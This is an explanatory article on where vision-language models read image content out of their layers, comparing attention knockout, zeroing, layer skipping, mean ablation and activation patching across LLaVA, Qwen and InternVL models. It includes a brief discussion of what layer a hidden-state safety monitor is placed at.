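# Where vision-language models read out image content, and how the depth differs between architectures

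## How an image becomes an answer, and what readout depth means

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text together and produces text. People use them to caption photographs, answer questions about scanned documents, read charts and operate software from screenshots. The textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides these models into three parts: a visual encoder that turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a language model that generates text, and a mechanism that connects the two.

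The language model is a stack of processing steps, called layers, and the image passes through many of them before the model produces an answer. Readout depth is the layer at which the image content that decides the answer leaves the vectors that carried it. People use "readout" for several events, which can happen at different layers even for the same model, image and question.

### From photograph to first word

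Suppose the photograph shows a street with a school bus that someone has painted blue, and the user types "What colour is the bus?"

The photograph measures 336 by 336 pixels. The vision encoder cuts it into 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in total, each 14 by 14 pixels. *From Drop-off to Recovery* (Wu, Kim and Akata, 2026) describes the same layout. The encoder turns each patch into a vector of around a thousand numbers, then updates the vectors over a couple of dozen layers, mixing information between patches in all directions. By the end, the vector for a patch of blue bodywork also contains some information about the wheels and the road nearby. This mixing complicates experiments that edit part of an image. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's internal vectors before and after editing one region, and warns that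 vectors outside the region can change too.

A small network called the projector (also the connector, adapter or merger) converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can use. It usually consists of two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function in between. Its outputs are the image tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or piece of a word, together with the vector that represents it. An image token occupies the same kind of slot but represents a patch or a group of patches. Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers to identify the kind of object each patch belonged to. With all three encoders they tried, the classifiers were less accurate on the projector's output than on its input. Accuracy rose again inside the language model, so the image tokens keep changing in useful ways after they enter it.

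Meanwhile, the model's tokenizer cuts the question into about six tokens, called the query tokens. The language model receives one row of tokens in this order: a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the image tokens, the query tokens, and a few formatting tokens that mark where the reply begins. *RI-Prune* (2026) gives the same order for current models. The last token in the row is called the final token. Image tokens make up most of the row, with 576 of them and only about six query tokens.

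The row now passes through the decoder layers, about thirty of them in a small model and eighty in a large one. Each layer updates the vector at every position, and the vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state there. A layer does two things. In the attention step, each token collects a weighted mixture of information from other tokens and adds it to its own state. In the feed-forward step, a small network processes each token's state separately and adds the result. If $h_i$ is the state of token $i$ on entering the layer and $h_i'$ its state on leaving, then

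$$\tilde h_i = h_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\,V h_j, \qquad h_i' = \tilde h_i + F(\tilde h_i)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share of token $i$'s mixture that comes from token $j$. The matrix $V$ is learned in training, and $F$ is the feed-forward network. Real layers also run many attention operations in parallel, called heads, and rescale the vectors, but neither affects the argument.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's state by an output matrix. This gives a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts the logits into probabilities and, in the simplest setting, outputs the most probable token. It then appends that token to the row and repeats the process.

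The model chooses its first word from the final token's state alone, and that token doesn't correspond to any part of the picture. Only attention moves information between tokens, since the feed-forward step works on each token separately. So if the model answers "blue" because of the photograph, attention in one or more layers moved the colour from the patches that cover the bus to the final token, either directly or through other tokens.

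### What the causal mask allows

Attention in a language model runs backwards only. Engineers train these models to predict the next token, and a token that could attend to later positions would have the answer in front of it. They therefore add a causal mask, which *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) writes out as follows:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad s_{ij} = \begin{cases} q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d} & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

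The model computes the vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$ from the two tokens' states, and $d$ is their dimension. The vector $q_i$ is called a "query", but it is unrelated to the query tokens. The better $q_i$ matches $k_j$, the higher the weight. A score of minus infinity gives a weight of exactly zero, so no information flows from a later token to an earlier one.

In the bus example, the image comes before the question, so the word "bus" can attend to all 576 image tokens, and the final token can attend to both the image and the question. Each image token can attend only to the system prompt, itself and earlier image tokens. *ViCA* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits the table of attention weights into four blocks, and the block for image tokens attending to later text is zero in every layer.

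The image tokens therefore have the same hidden states, at every layer, whether the user asks about the colour of the bus or the number of pedestrians. They have to contain the information any question might need, and the selection happens in the text tokens. This no longer holds when the question comes before the image. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) compared image-token states with those from a run that contained only the image, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. With the question after the image, the average was 0.91, and they attribute the small difference to the system prompt. With the question first, it fell to 0.86 on average and to 0.62 for the most affected patches. A readout depth measured with the image first may therefore not hold when the question comes first.

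The mask also applies within the image, where it makes less sense. The model receives the patches row by row, so the top-left patch can't attend to any other patch, while the bottom-right patch can attend to all of them. A bus in the top corner of the photograph is therefore at a disadvantage because of its position. Wu and colleagues found this effect in their classifiers' accuracy, and it disappeared when they let image tokens attend to one another in both directions.

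### Three ways into the language model

Single-entry models, such as LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, insert image tokens once, at the input. The decoder layers then update them alongside the text.

DeepStack models also start with image tokens at the input, but then add more image features to the same positions over the first few decoder layers. In Qwen3-VL, these features come from three intermediate levels of the vision encoder (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*). In the original DeepStack model, they come from a higher-resolution view of the image (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026, *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*).

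The third design keeps the image out of the row. It adds cross-attention layers between the ordinary decoder layers, and in these the text tokens attend to image features that the decoder never updates. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a model with one such layer after every fourth ordinary layer. Because the row contains no image tokens, one cannot examine what the token for a given patch holds after, say, decoder layer 12.

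### Four events that go by the name of readout

In the blue bus example, a researcher studying a single-entry model can test whether the colour is decodable from the image tokens. She collects the hidden states of the bus patches from many photographs of buses in different colours and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to name the colour. If the probe succeeds on new photographs at layer 2, the colour information is present at that layer, but this doesn't show whether the model uses it.

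In later layers, the colour may be copied into the question's tokens. The token "bus" attends to the patches that show the bus, and its hidden state comes to represent blue. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) calls this route through the query tokens the text-mediated pathway, and finds that for some tasks models skip it and use a direct pathway from the image tokens to the final token.

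By either route, the colour has to reach the final token. To find out at which layer it does, a researcher can run the model on two photographs that differ only in the colour of the bus, one blue and one red, and then repeat the blue run, but at one layer replace the final token's state with its state from the red run. If that layer is, say, layer 10, the model still answers "blue", because the colour had not yet reached the final token and later layers copy it from tokens that hold the blue version. At layer 20 the answer changes to "red", because by then the final token's state carried the colour in a form that the remaining layers use.

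Information about a bus's colour can reach the final token without determining the answer. School buses are yellow in most of the text and pictures that a model trains on, so "yellow" starts with an advantage even when the bus in the image is blue. Researchers can track the two words with the logit lens, which applies the output matrix to the final token's state at an intermediate layer, as if the model ended there, and compare the logits for "blue" and "yellow". "Yellow" may have the higher logit for many layers before "blue" overtakes it. If "blue" never does, the model gives the wrong colour even though the right one was in its hidden states throughout.

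In an imaginary model with 32 decoder layers, the four events might look like this:

| Event | Layer |
|---|---|
| A probe can name the colour from the image tokens | 2 |
| The query token "bus" carries the colour | 13 |
| Swapping the final token's state flips the answer | 19 |
| "Blue" overtakes "yellow" | 26 |

The layer numbers in the example are invented, but the spread is realistic. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, showed ten models pictures such as a blue banana. Probes could detect the colour a tenth of the way through the layers in every model, but the average depth at which the pictured colour overtook the expected one ranged from 36% to 71% across models. The content of the picture can also fail to reach the answer. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used pictures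 of animals with an edited number of legs, such as a three-legged ostrich. In about half or more of the cases where the two Qwen models they tested gave the animal's usual count, a probe on the final token's state had favoured the true count at some intermediate layer.

In the definition of readout depth, information "leaves" a set of tokens when changing those tokens no longer changes the answer. Attention copies information without removing it, so a probe may well find blue in the bus patches right up to layer 32, even though the answer by then depends on a copy in later tokens. In the imaginary model, the colour leaves the image tokens at about layer 13 and the query tokens at about layer 19. Either layer could be called the readout depth, so a figure means little unless we know which tokens it refers to and which method produced it.

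### Absolute and relative depth

Absolute depth is a layer's number, counting up from the input. Relative depth is that number divided by the total number of decoder layers. Both are necessary because models differ in how many layers they have. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues worked with three such models: Qwen2.5-VL-32B has 64 decoder layers, Gemma-3-12B has 48 and InternVL3-8B has 28. Layer 20 is at a relative depth of 31% in the first, 42% in the second and 71% in the third.

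Layer-numbering conventions differ, which causes mistakes. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues, like most code, number layers from zero, so their layer 19 is the twentieth layer. In a 28-layer model, being off by one shifts the relative depth by almost four percentage points. Relative depth puts two models on the same scale, but that is no reason to think the layers halfway up each of them do the same job.

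### Why the event matters for a monitor

A monitor reads a model's hidden states while it runs and flags content or behaviour of concern. It might need to catch cases where a photograph makes an innocent question dangerous, such as "Can I cross now?" next to a red light, an example from Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues. A monitor on the image tokens can detect the red light from an early layer. But if the image comes before the question, those tokens contain no information about the question at any layer, so the monitor can't distinguish this request from a harmless one about the same street. A monitor on the final token can detect the question but not the light if it reads too low a layer. At higher layers it can detect both, but they are mixed with the model's own judgement, which may be wrong. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found that a simple readout of the final token predicted the model's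 judgement, including its mistakes, better than it predicted the correct label. Whoever installs the monitor has to decide which of these signals it should detect, then look for a depth that was measured with a test for that signal.

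## Blocking attention and removing image tokens: when the model stops needing the image

Researchers can measure readout depth by disrupting the model at a known layer and checking whether it still answers correctly. In the blue bus example, they can stop the final token from attending to the bus patches in layers 10 to 14. Whether the answer stays "blue" or changes to "yellow" shows whether the model could do without that connection at that depth. Researchers have also erased the image tokens at one layer and made them skip layers. The results seem to contradict each other unless we account for what each intervention leaves intact.

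### How attention knockout works

Attention knockout blocks chosen tokens from attending to others. Mor Geva and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to study how text-only language models recall facts. It works in the same way as the causal mask. The researcher picks a set of source tokens $S$, a set of receiving tokens $R$ and a set of layers. In those layers, and in every attention head, she overwrites the scores that connect them:

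$$s_{ij} = -\infty \quad \text{for } i \in R,\ j \in S$$

The rest of the model runs as usual. The attention weights still have to sum to one, so, as Salazar and colleagues note, the surviving weights grow. In the first blocked layer each becomes

$$a'_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - \sum_{k \in S} a_{ik}}$$

If the final token puts 20% of its attention on the image, blocking the image multiplies its attention to everything else by 1.25. Some of the damage may come from this extra weight on other tokens rather than from the missing image.

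The choice of $S$ and $R$ determines which pathway the test blocks. Preventing the final token from attending to the image tokens blocks the direct pathway. Preventing the query tokens from attending to the image tokens blocks the text-mediated pathway at its start, and preventing the final token from attending to the query tokens blocks it at its end. $S$ can also be an image region, such as the patches that cover the bus.

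Blocking attention at a single layer often does little, because the image tokens keep their content and the next layer can copy it. Most studies therefore block a window of consecutive layers and slide it through the model. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses windows of nine layers. It also tests seven widths, from one layer to 15, on one type of question. The pattern held across widths, but wider windows caused larger drops and gradually merged two dips into one. A nine-layer window covers more than a fifth of a 40-layer model, so a dip "around layer 10" could come from anywhere between layers 6 and 14.

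The researcher also has to choose what to measure. Zhang and colleagues measured the relative change in the probability of the original answer, $(p_2 - p_1)/p_1$, where $p_1$ is the probability before the knockout and $p_2$ the probability after it. Accuracy is less sensitive. If the probability of "blue" falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the relative change is −44%, but the model still answers "blue" and accuracy doesn't change.

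Accuracy also needs a floor, because models answer many questions about images correctly without seeing the image. LLaVA-1.5-7B gets 76.6% on the VQAv2 benchmark with the images and 42.4% without them, according to Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*. They therefore rescale performance:

$$\text{normalised performance} = \frac{\text{score after intervention} - \text{score without image}}{\text{full score} - \text{score without image}}$$

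A value of 1 means the intervention left the score unchanged, and 0 means the score dropped to what the model gets without the image. Values can fall slightly outside this range because an intervention sometimes improves the score or lowers it more than removing the image would.

### Two results from 2024 that seemed to conflict

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA-1.5 to name objects, using 100 questions they wrote, such as "What is on the bed?" They started the model's reply with "It is a" and looked at the next word. They blocked the final token from attending either to the object's patches and their immediate neighbours, or to the rest of the image. The table gives the share of performance that remained.

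| Layers blocked | Object and neighbours | Rest of the image |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 5–14 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 11–20 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 15–24 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 21–31 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| All | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Blocking attention to the object caused the largest loss in layers 15 to 24, and Neo and colleagues concluded that the final token gets object information directly from the image tokens in the middle to late layers. With 100 questions, a difference of 0.02 is about two answers, so only the larger gaps in the table are meaningful.

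The bottom row is hard to explain if the final token only reads the image tokens directly, because the model kept two thirds of its performance with that connection cut in every layer. Neo and colleagues had also run a harsher test on the same questions. They replaced the object's image tokens and their neighbours, at the input, with an average image token computed from 50,000 other pictures. LLaVA then lost 87% of its previously correct answers, but it lost none when 40 random tokens were replaced instead. So the model did need those patches, but for many questions the final token didn't need to attend to them, and their content must have been able to reach it some other way.

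Zhang and colleagues found evidence for another way. They used six types of question from the GQA dataset, about 920 of each, and kept only the ones a model answered correctly. The questions asked about attributes ("wood or metal?"), spatial relations, and what two objects had in common. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, stopping the final token from attending to the image had a negligible effect on five of the six types. Stopping it from attending to the question tokens in the middle layers clearly reduced the answer's probability on all six types, by up to about 30% on one of them.

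Blocking attention from the question tokens to the image lowered the probability of the answer the most. The probability fell by about 60% on average in layers 0 to 4, then again around layer 10, by about 21% on four of the question types and by less on the other two. GQA marks the position of each object, so Zhang and colleagues could separate the patches showing the objects in the question from the remaining patches. The early drop came mostly from blocking the remaining patches and the later one from blocking the relevant objects. They concluded that the question tokens first take in a general impression of the picture, then the details that the question asks for, and that the final token collects the result from them. Three other LLaVA models showed the same order, although the first drop was smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

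Both studies applied the same technique to LLaVA models, but one found a direct pathway and the other a text-mediated one. The obvious difference between the studies is in their questions. Naming an object is simpler than comparing two, and half of Zhang and colleagues' question types list the possible answers, which gives the query tokens something to match against the image. This fits what Salazar and colleagues later found by a different method, that the pathway depends on the task.

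### Erasing the image at one layer

A cruder test than blocking attention is to overwrite the image tokens themselves. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, set the states of all image tokens to zero at one layer, let the model continue, and repeated this for every layer. They ran the test on seven models and six benchmarks, which included questions about photographs, scanned documents and text in street scenes.

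Setting the image tokens to zero at a given layer leaves later layers with only the image content that the text tokens have already copied. The test therefore measures how much of the needed content the text tokens hold by that layer.

In all seven models, zeroing at a shallow layer sharply reduced accuracy, most of all at a few particular layers. Beyond layers 18 to 20, performance stayed roughly stable, so the text tokens seem to hold what the answer requires by then. Consistent with this, Zhang and colleagues removed the image tokens from the last 20 layers of a 40-layer LLaVA model and accuracy held.

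Song and colleagues also report that in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-Next and two related models, zeroing at a deep layer, such as layer 29, hurt accuracy again after a long stretch of layers where it had not. They call this a "review" layer because they think the model uses the image again before it answers. Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL had no such layer. As further evidence, they compared the attention that each layer gives to the image with that of the last layer. The difference rose again at layer 29 in the two LLaVA models but stayed small after layer 24 in the Qwen models.

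The result at layer 25 counts against the "review" interpretation. Zeroing the image tokens there also removes the image from layer 29, because nothing restores it. If the model needed the image at layer 29, zeroing at layer 25 should have hurt as well, but it did little harm. The drop at layer 29 may be a reaction to the zeros themselves. A token with a state of zero gets an attention score of zero, at least in models like LLaVA whose attention has no bias terms. A score of zero still produces a positive weight, so hundreds of zeroed tokens can absorb attention and contribute nothing. Zeros inserted at layer 25, unlike those inserted at layer 29, have four layers to take on more ordinary values before layer 29. Replacing the image tokens with an average state would help separate the two explanations. The shift in attention at layer 29 doesn't settle the matter, since a model can attend to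 tokens without its answer depending on them.

### Making the image skip layers

Palacios and colleagues used a gentler intervention that they call layer skipping. Within a chosen range of layers, such as 0 to 5, they block all text tokens, including the final token, from attending to the image. They also stop these layers from updating the image tokens, so the next layer after the range receives the image tokens exactly as they were at the start.

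In LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B and InternVL2-8B, withholding the image from the first six layers left normalised performance above 90%, averaged over six benchmarks with 2,000 questions each. Withholding it from around half of the layers reduced performance to the level of a model with no image. When the image was withheld from a sliding window of five layers, a window at the very beginning or very end of the network made no difference. The largest drops came around layer 8 in LLaVA, layer 16 in OneVision and layer 12 in InternVL2. These layers are about 25%, 44% and 38% of the way through their networks, so the depth differs between these single-entry models even with the same method and tasks.

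Text tokens can't skip layers in this way. When Palacios and colleagues removed a few early layers on text-only tasks, performance fell almost to chance. They suggest this is partly because early layers assemble word pieces into words and phrases, a step image tokens don't need. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests that image tokens have little need for the early layers. Judging by the length of their vectors, image tokens enter the language model already resembling the states found in its middle layers, and the first few layers change them little and can make results worse.

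Palacios and colleagues also ran a plain knockout, which blocks the text tokens from the image but lets the layers keep updating the image tokens. Subtracting one result from the other isolates the effect of the image tokens' own updates. In LLaVA the two curves fell together, so skipping hurts mostly because the text tokens can no longer read the image. In OneVision, blocking the text from the image between layers 6 and 12 did no harm, but skipping those layers did a lot, because they process the image tokens in ways that the text tokens depend on later. Fan and colleagues had found that most standard tasks hardly suffer when image tokens bypass their own attention and feed-forward steps, except for a few vision-heavy tasks. The OneVision result suggests that the harm from bypassing these steps also depends on the model.

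### Why zeroing and skipping disagree about early layers

Taken at face value, the results of Song and colleagues show that the model needs the image most in early layers, while those of Palacios and colleagues show that it can do without the image there. Both studies used LLaVA-1.5, so a difference between models can't fully explain the conflict.

Suppose that the question tokens collect the colour of the bus at layer 10. Zeroing the image at layer 3 destroys this information before anything has read it, so the model fails. Skipping the first six layers hides the image until layer 6 and then returns it intact, in time for layer 10, so the model succeeds. The model therefore still needs the image after layer 3 but doesn't need it before layer 6. Together, the tests bracket the depth at which the reading has to happen. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, that range is roughly layer 6 to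 layer 20, or 19% to 63% of the way through.

| Intervention | What remains available | What a drop in accuracy implies |
|---|---|---|
| Block all text from the image in layers *a* to *b* | The image before *a* and after *b* | The text had to read the image somewhere between *a* and *b* |
| Zero the image tokens at layer *a* | Only what the text copied before *a* | Needed content had not yet left the image tokens, or the zeros did harm |
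| Skip layers 0 to *a* for the image | The original image tokens after *a* | The model had to read or process the image before *a* |
| Freeze the image tokens from layer *a* | The image tokens as they stood at *a* | Later updates to the image tokens mattered |

The freezing test in the last row stops updates to the image tokens but lets the text tokens attend to them throughout. *Attend, Transform, or Silence* (2026) reports that freezing the image tokens after layer 24 caused only marginal losses on four benchmarks in two model architectures, although the tokens would otherwise have kept changing substantially. *ShortV* (2025) froze them one layer at a time in LLaVA-1.5 and found the first and the deep layers least important. Freezing them in the last layer has no effect, because no later layer can carry the updated content to the final token.

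Zhang and colleagues' first dip, in layers 0 to 4, still seems inconsistent with the harmless early windows that Palacios and colleagues report. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, since Palacios and colleagues got similar results on the 13B version of LLaVA. The difference probably arises because Zhang and colleagues recorded the probability of the answer, which can fall by 60% without a change in the top word, and because their nine-layer window centred on layer 4 reaches layer 8. The early layers may well contribute to the model's confidence in an answer it would have given anyway.

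### Replacing the computation with an average

Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, put both bounds on one scale with a method designed to reduce the computation models need. They recorded the average output of each layer's internal matrix multiplications over the image tokens of 100 examples. In chosen layers, they used that average for every image token in place of the real computation. A text token that attends to the image in such a layer gets the same generic content from every patch. The image tokens' states still carry forward, so a later layer that runs normally can read them.

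The experiment averaged image tokens in two sweeps. The forward sweep started at the input layer and moved up, which delays access to the image much as layer skipping does. The backward sweep started at the output layer and moved down, which ends access to the image at a certain depth. Averaging did little damage in the early and late layers, but it did harm performance in a middle band. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has 36 layers, this band was roughly layers 14 to 21, or 39% to 58% of the depth. Averaging text tokens was damaging at almost every depth.

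Across two Qwen and two LLaVA models, averaging the layers that looked safe removed 55% of the computation and kept about 94% of the original accuracy. Chowdhury and colleagues chose the layers for each benchmark using 100 validation questions and a tolerance for lost accuracy. A slightly higher tolerance can greatly reduce accuracy. On POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 87.5% unmodified, 85.8% with a 3% tolerance, and 52.6% with a 5% tolerance, which is little better than guessing. The layers chosen at 5% had seemed acceptable on the 100 validation questions, but they were not acceptable on the full test of 8,800.

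When they used zeros or random noise as filler instead of the average, accuracy fell sooner, particularly on ScienceQA, a set of science questions with pictures. Some of the accuracy loss in a zeroing experiment therefore comes from feeding the model states unlike any that occurred in training. Neo and colleagues used an average token to avoid this, since image tokens usually have much longer vectors than text tokens.

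### Need and use

If accuracy drops after one of these interventions but not after a control, such as intervening on random tokens, then nothing else in the model could make up for what was taken away. The absence of a drop is harder to interpret, because the model may have another route to the same information. For example, the final token might normally take "blue" from the bus patches while the query token "bus" holds a spare copy. Blocking either the direct or the text-mediated pathway alone would then change nothing, so each would look irrelevant, even though the model fails when both are blocked. Salazar and colleagues found that models that normally use the direct pathway switch to the query tokens when it is blocked.

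Palacios and colleagues avoid this problem because their knockout blocks both routes at once, but this means it can't show which route the content took. A similar effect across layers could still influence their results. A model that keeps 90% of its performance when the image arrives six layers late may normally read much of the content in those six layers and read it later only because of the delay. The lower end of the bracket for LLaVA is the latest point at which the model can start reading without much loss, and it may normally start earlier.

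To learn what the model normally does, a researcher has to leave every connection in place and change only the content passing through it, as in the swap between the blue-bus and red-bus runs.

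## Swapping internal states between paired images: which tokens the answer is read from

Swapping internal states between paired images is a form of causal patching. The researcher runs a model on two pictures with the same question but different correct answers, copies hidden states from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes. Researchers studying text-only models developed the technique, which is also called activation patching, causal tracing or an interchange intervention.

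### One swap, step by step

The researcher first chooses a pair of inputs. In the bus example, she needs two photographs that differ only in the colour of the bus, blue in one and red in the other. The question is the same word for word, so every token in one run has a counterpart in the other. She then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the model on the red bus and save every token's hidden state after every layer.
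2. Run it on the blue bus and record the probability of "red", which should be close to zero.
3. Run the blue bus again, but after one chosen layer overwrite the states of one group of tokens with the saved states from the red run. The remaining layers run as usual.
4. Record the new probability of "red".
5. Repeat for every layer and for three groups: the image tokens, the query tokens and the final token.

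The swap can only locate information that differs between the two runs. Both photographs show the same street, and both runs contain a question about colour, so the test can't find the states that carry those facts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a text example in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Swapping between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds the states that carry the landmark, while swapping between English and Italian versions of the Colosseum sentence finds the states that carry the language.

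The swapped states contain whatever those tokens collected in earlier layers. If the query token "bus" copies the colour from the image at layer 13, its state from the red run contains "red" from layer 13 onwards. The two pathways should therefore produce different patterns. On the direct pathway, swapping the image tokens changes the answer until the final token has collected the colour, and swapping the query tokens has no effect at any layer. On the text-mediated pathway, the answer changes when the image tokens are swapped in the lower layers, the query tokens in a middle band, or the final token after that.

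### The restoration score

Salazar and colleagues express the effect of a swap as a restoration score. It tracks the probability of "red", the correct answer for the paired picture. Let $p_{\text{blue}}$ be that probability when the model sees the blue bus, $p_{\text{red}}$ when it sees the red bus, and $p_\ell$ when it sees the blue bus but receives the swapped states at layer $\ell$:

$$\text{restoration score} = \frac{p_\ell - p_{\text{blue}}}{p_{\text{red}} - p_{\text{blue}}}$$

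The score is the increase in the probability of "red" caused by the swap, divided by the increase caused by replacing the whole photograph. A score of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means it had the same effect as replacing the photograph. Salazar and colleagues clip scores to this range and use only pairs in which the model answers correctly for both pictures.

Suppose that the model gives "red" a probability of 0.02 for the blue bus and 0.92 for the red one. The denominator is then 0.90. If swapping the image tokens at layer 8 raises the probability to 0.83, the score is (0.83 − 0.02) / 0.90 = 0.90. With more invented probabilities, a 32-layer model on the text-mediated pathway might give these scores:

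| States swapped (invented scores) | Layer 8 | Layer 18 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Query tokens | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Final token | 0.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

A score based on probabilities can miss a partial effect. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They prefer the logit difference, which here is the logit of "red" minus the logit of "blue". Suppose this difference is −12 for the blue bus and +12 for the red one, and swapping the query tokens moves it from −12 to −6. That is a quarter of the distance, but the probability of "red" rises only from almost zero to about 0.25%, so the restoration score is practically 0. A score of 0 for the query tokens therefore doesn't prove that they contribute nothing. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching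 in Language Models* (2023) also reports that the choice of metric and the method of altering the input can change the conclusions of a patching study.

### Three kinds of question, two pathways

Salazar and colleagues ran most of their tests on Qwen3-VL-4B and repeated the main ones on InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. They used three kinds of question: what an object is (recognition), where it is in the picture (localisation), and where it is relative to another object (relation).

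Each kind of question has 400 generated pictures of coloured shapes on a white background. The recognition and localisation pictures contain one shape at the top, bottom, left or right, and the relation pictures have a second shape in the centre. In the paired picture, the only change is that the shape is different, for example a star instead of a circle, or that it moves to another side. The model answered every question correctly with the picture and about 25% correctly without it, which is the rate expected from guessing among four options.

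Photographs are harder to pair. For relations and localisation, they mirrored photographs where the answer was "left" or "right", which reverses the answer. For recognition, they paired photographs of different objects that share a question, such as "What is the person holding?" They kept only the pairs in which the model got both pictures right, which left 959 relation pairs, 1,770 localisation pairs and 61 recognition pairs.

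The first test swaps the query tokens' internal states between the paired images in every layer at once. The image tokens then hold the content of one picture and the query tokens hold the content of the other, so the answer shows which set of tokens the final token reads from.

| Question | Pictures | Pairs | Answer follows the query tokens | Answer follows the image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
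| Recognition | Shapes | 200 | 0% | 100% |
| Recognition | Photographs | 61 | 3% | 97% |
| Relations | Shapes | 200 | 98% | 2% |
| Relations | Photographs | 959 | 91% | 9% |
| Localisation | Shapes | 200 | 0% | 100% |
| Localisation | Photographs | 1,770 | 90% | 10% |

The layer-by-layer swaps agreed with these results. For recognition questions, swapping the query tokens had no effect at any layer, so the final token takes the object's identity directly from the image tokens. For relation questions, the information moves from the image tokens to the query tokens in intermediate layers, after which swapping the image tokens had no effect. Swapping three neighbouring layers at a time gave the same pattern, so the single-layer swaps had not missed content spread over adjacent layers.

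The split doesn't seem to depend on model size. The 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL followed the same pathways, although the 8B version answered from the image tokens for about 20% of the relation questions about shapes. InternVL3.5 showed the same pattern with somewhat lower scores. LLaVA-1.5 differed in that it used the query tokens for localisation even with shapes.

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found, in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, that models attach an object's location to the hidden state of the word that names it, then reason about those locations through the text tokens. This may be what the query tokens are doing in relation questions. If the question is whether the dog is to the left of the cat, the "dog" and "cat" tokens come to hold the two positions, and the model can compare them without going back to the image.

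### What moves a question from one pathway to the other

The model answers "Where is the star in the image?" through the direct pathway when the picture contains one shape on a white background, but answers the same question through the text-mediated pathway when the picture is a photograph. Salazar and colleagues suggest that because a photograph contains distractors, the model may have to find the named object before it can give its position. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by adding distractors to the shape pictures, and the two sets of images differ in other ways too. For example, mirroring a photograph moves everything in it, while the paired shape pictures differ only in the position of one shape.

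The prompt can also change the pathway. Salazar and colleagues compared an open version of each question, asking for a single word, with a version that lists the possible answers ("Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle"). Listing the answers moved recognition towards the text-mediated pathway, and swapping the query tokens in the middle layers now often changed the answer. Accuracy hardly changed, so the questions had not become harder. The listed words may give the model places to record a match with the picture. For relations and localisation, listing the answers changed the scores slightly but not the main pathway.

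Rewording the question alone had little effect. The main pathway was the same across several paraphrases of each question, such as "State the position of the star relative to the circle".

### The layer at which content leaves the image tokens

Salazar and colleagues say the transfer happens in "intermediate" layers. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give layer numbers for seven models in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, using a different kind of image pair. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly from a clear photograph but incorrectly when the photograph was blurred, noisy or dark. They then ran the model on the degraded photograph, replaced the states of all image tokens at one layer with those from the clear photograph, and counted how many answers became correct again.

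Swapping the internal states of the image tokens between paired images recovered 92–100% of the answers at the first layer tested and 0–2% at the last. Swapping everything after the image instead (the query tokens, formatting tokens and final token) recovered 1–3% at the first layer and 99–100% at the last.

The two directions of a swap usually test different things. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying clean states into a corrupted run tests whether those states are sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted states into a clean run tests whether the clean states were necessary. If two components each hold a complete copy of the information, restoring either one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one leaves the answer unchanged.

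Two of these experiments are the same under the grouping that Bhutani and colleagues chose, which divides the tokens into the prefix before the image ($P$), the image tokens ($I$) and everything after the image ($T$). The causal mask keeps the prefix identical in both runs, so copying degraded image states into the clear run gives $[P, I_{\text{degraded}}, T_{\text{clear}}]$. Copying clear text states into the degraded run gives the same combination, and the remaining layers compute the same answer from it. A single measurement therefore tests both whether the clear image states are still necessary and whether the clear text states are already sufficient.

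The text states become sufficient slightly before the depth where the image states stop being sufficient. Between these two depths, either group alone recovers at least about half of the answers. Bhutani and colleagues call this range a redundancy band. The fractions in the table come from interpolating between layers.

| Model | Decoder layers | Text states sufficient from | Image states sufficient until | Width of band |
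|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 8.7 | 10.0 | 1.3 |
| Idefics3-8B | 32 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 9.6 | 13.0 | 3.4 |
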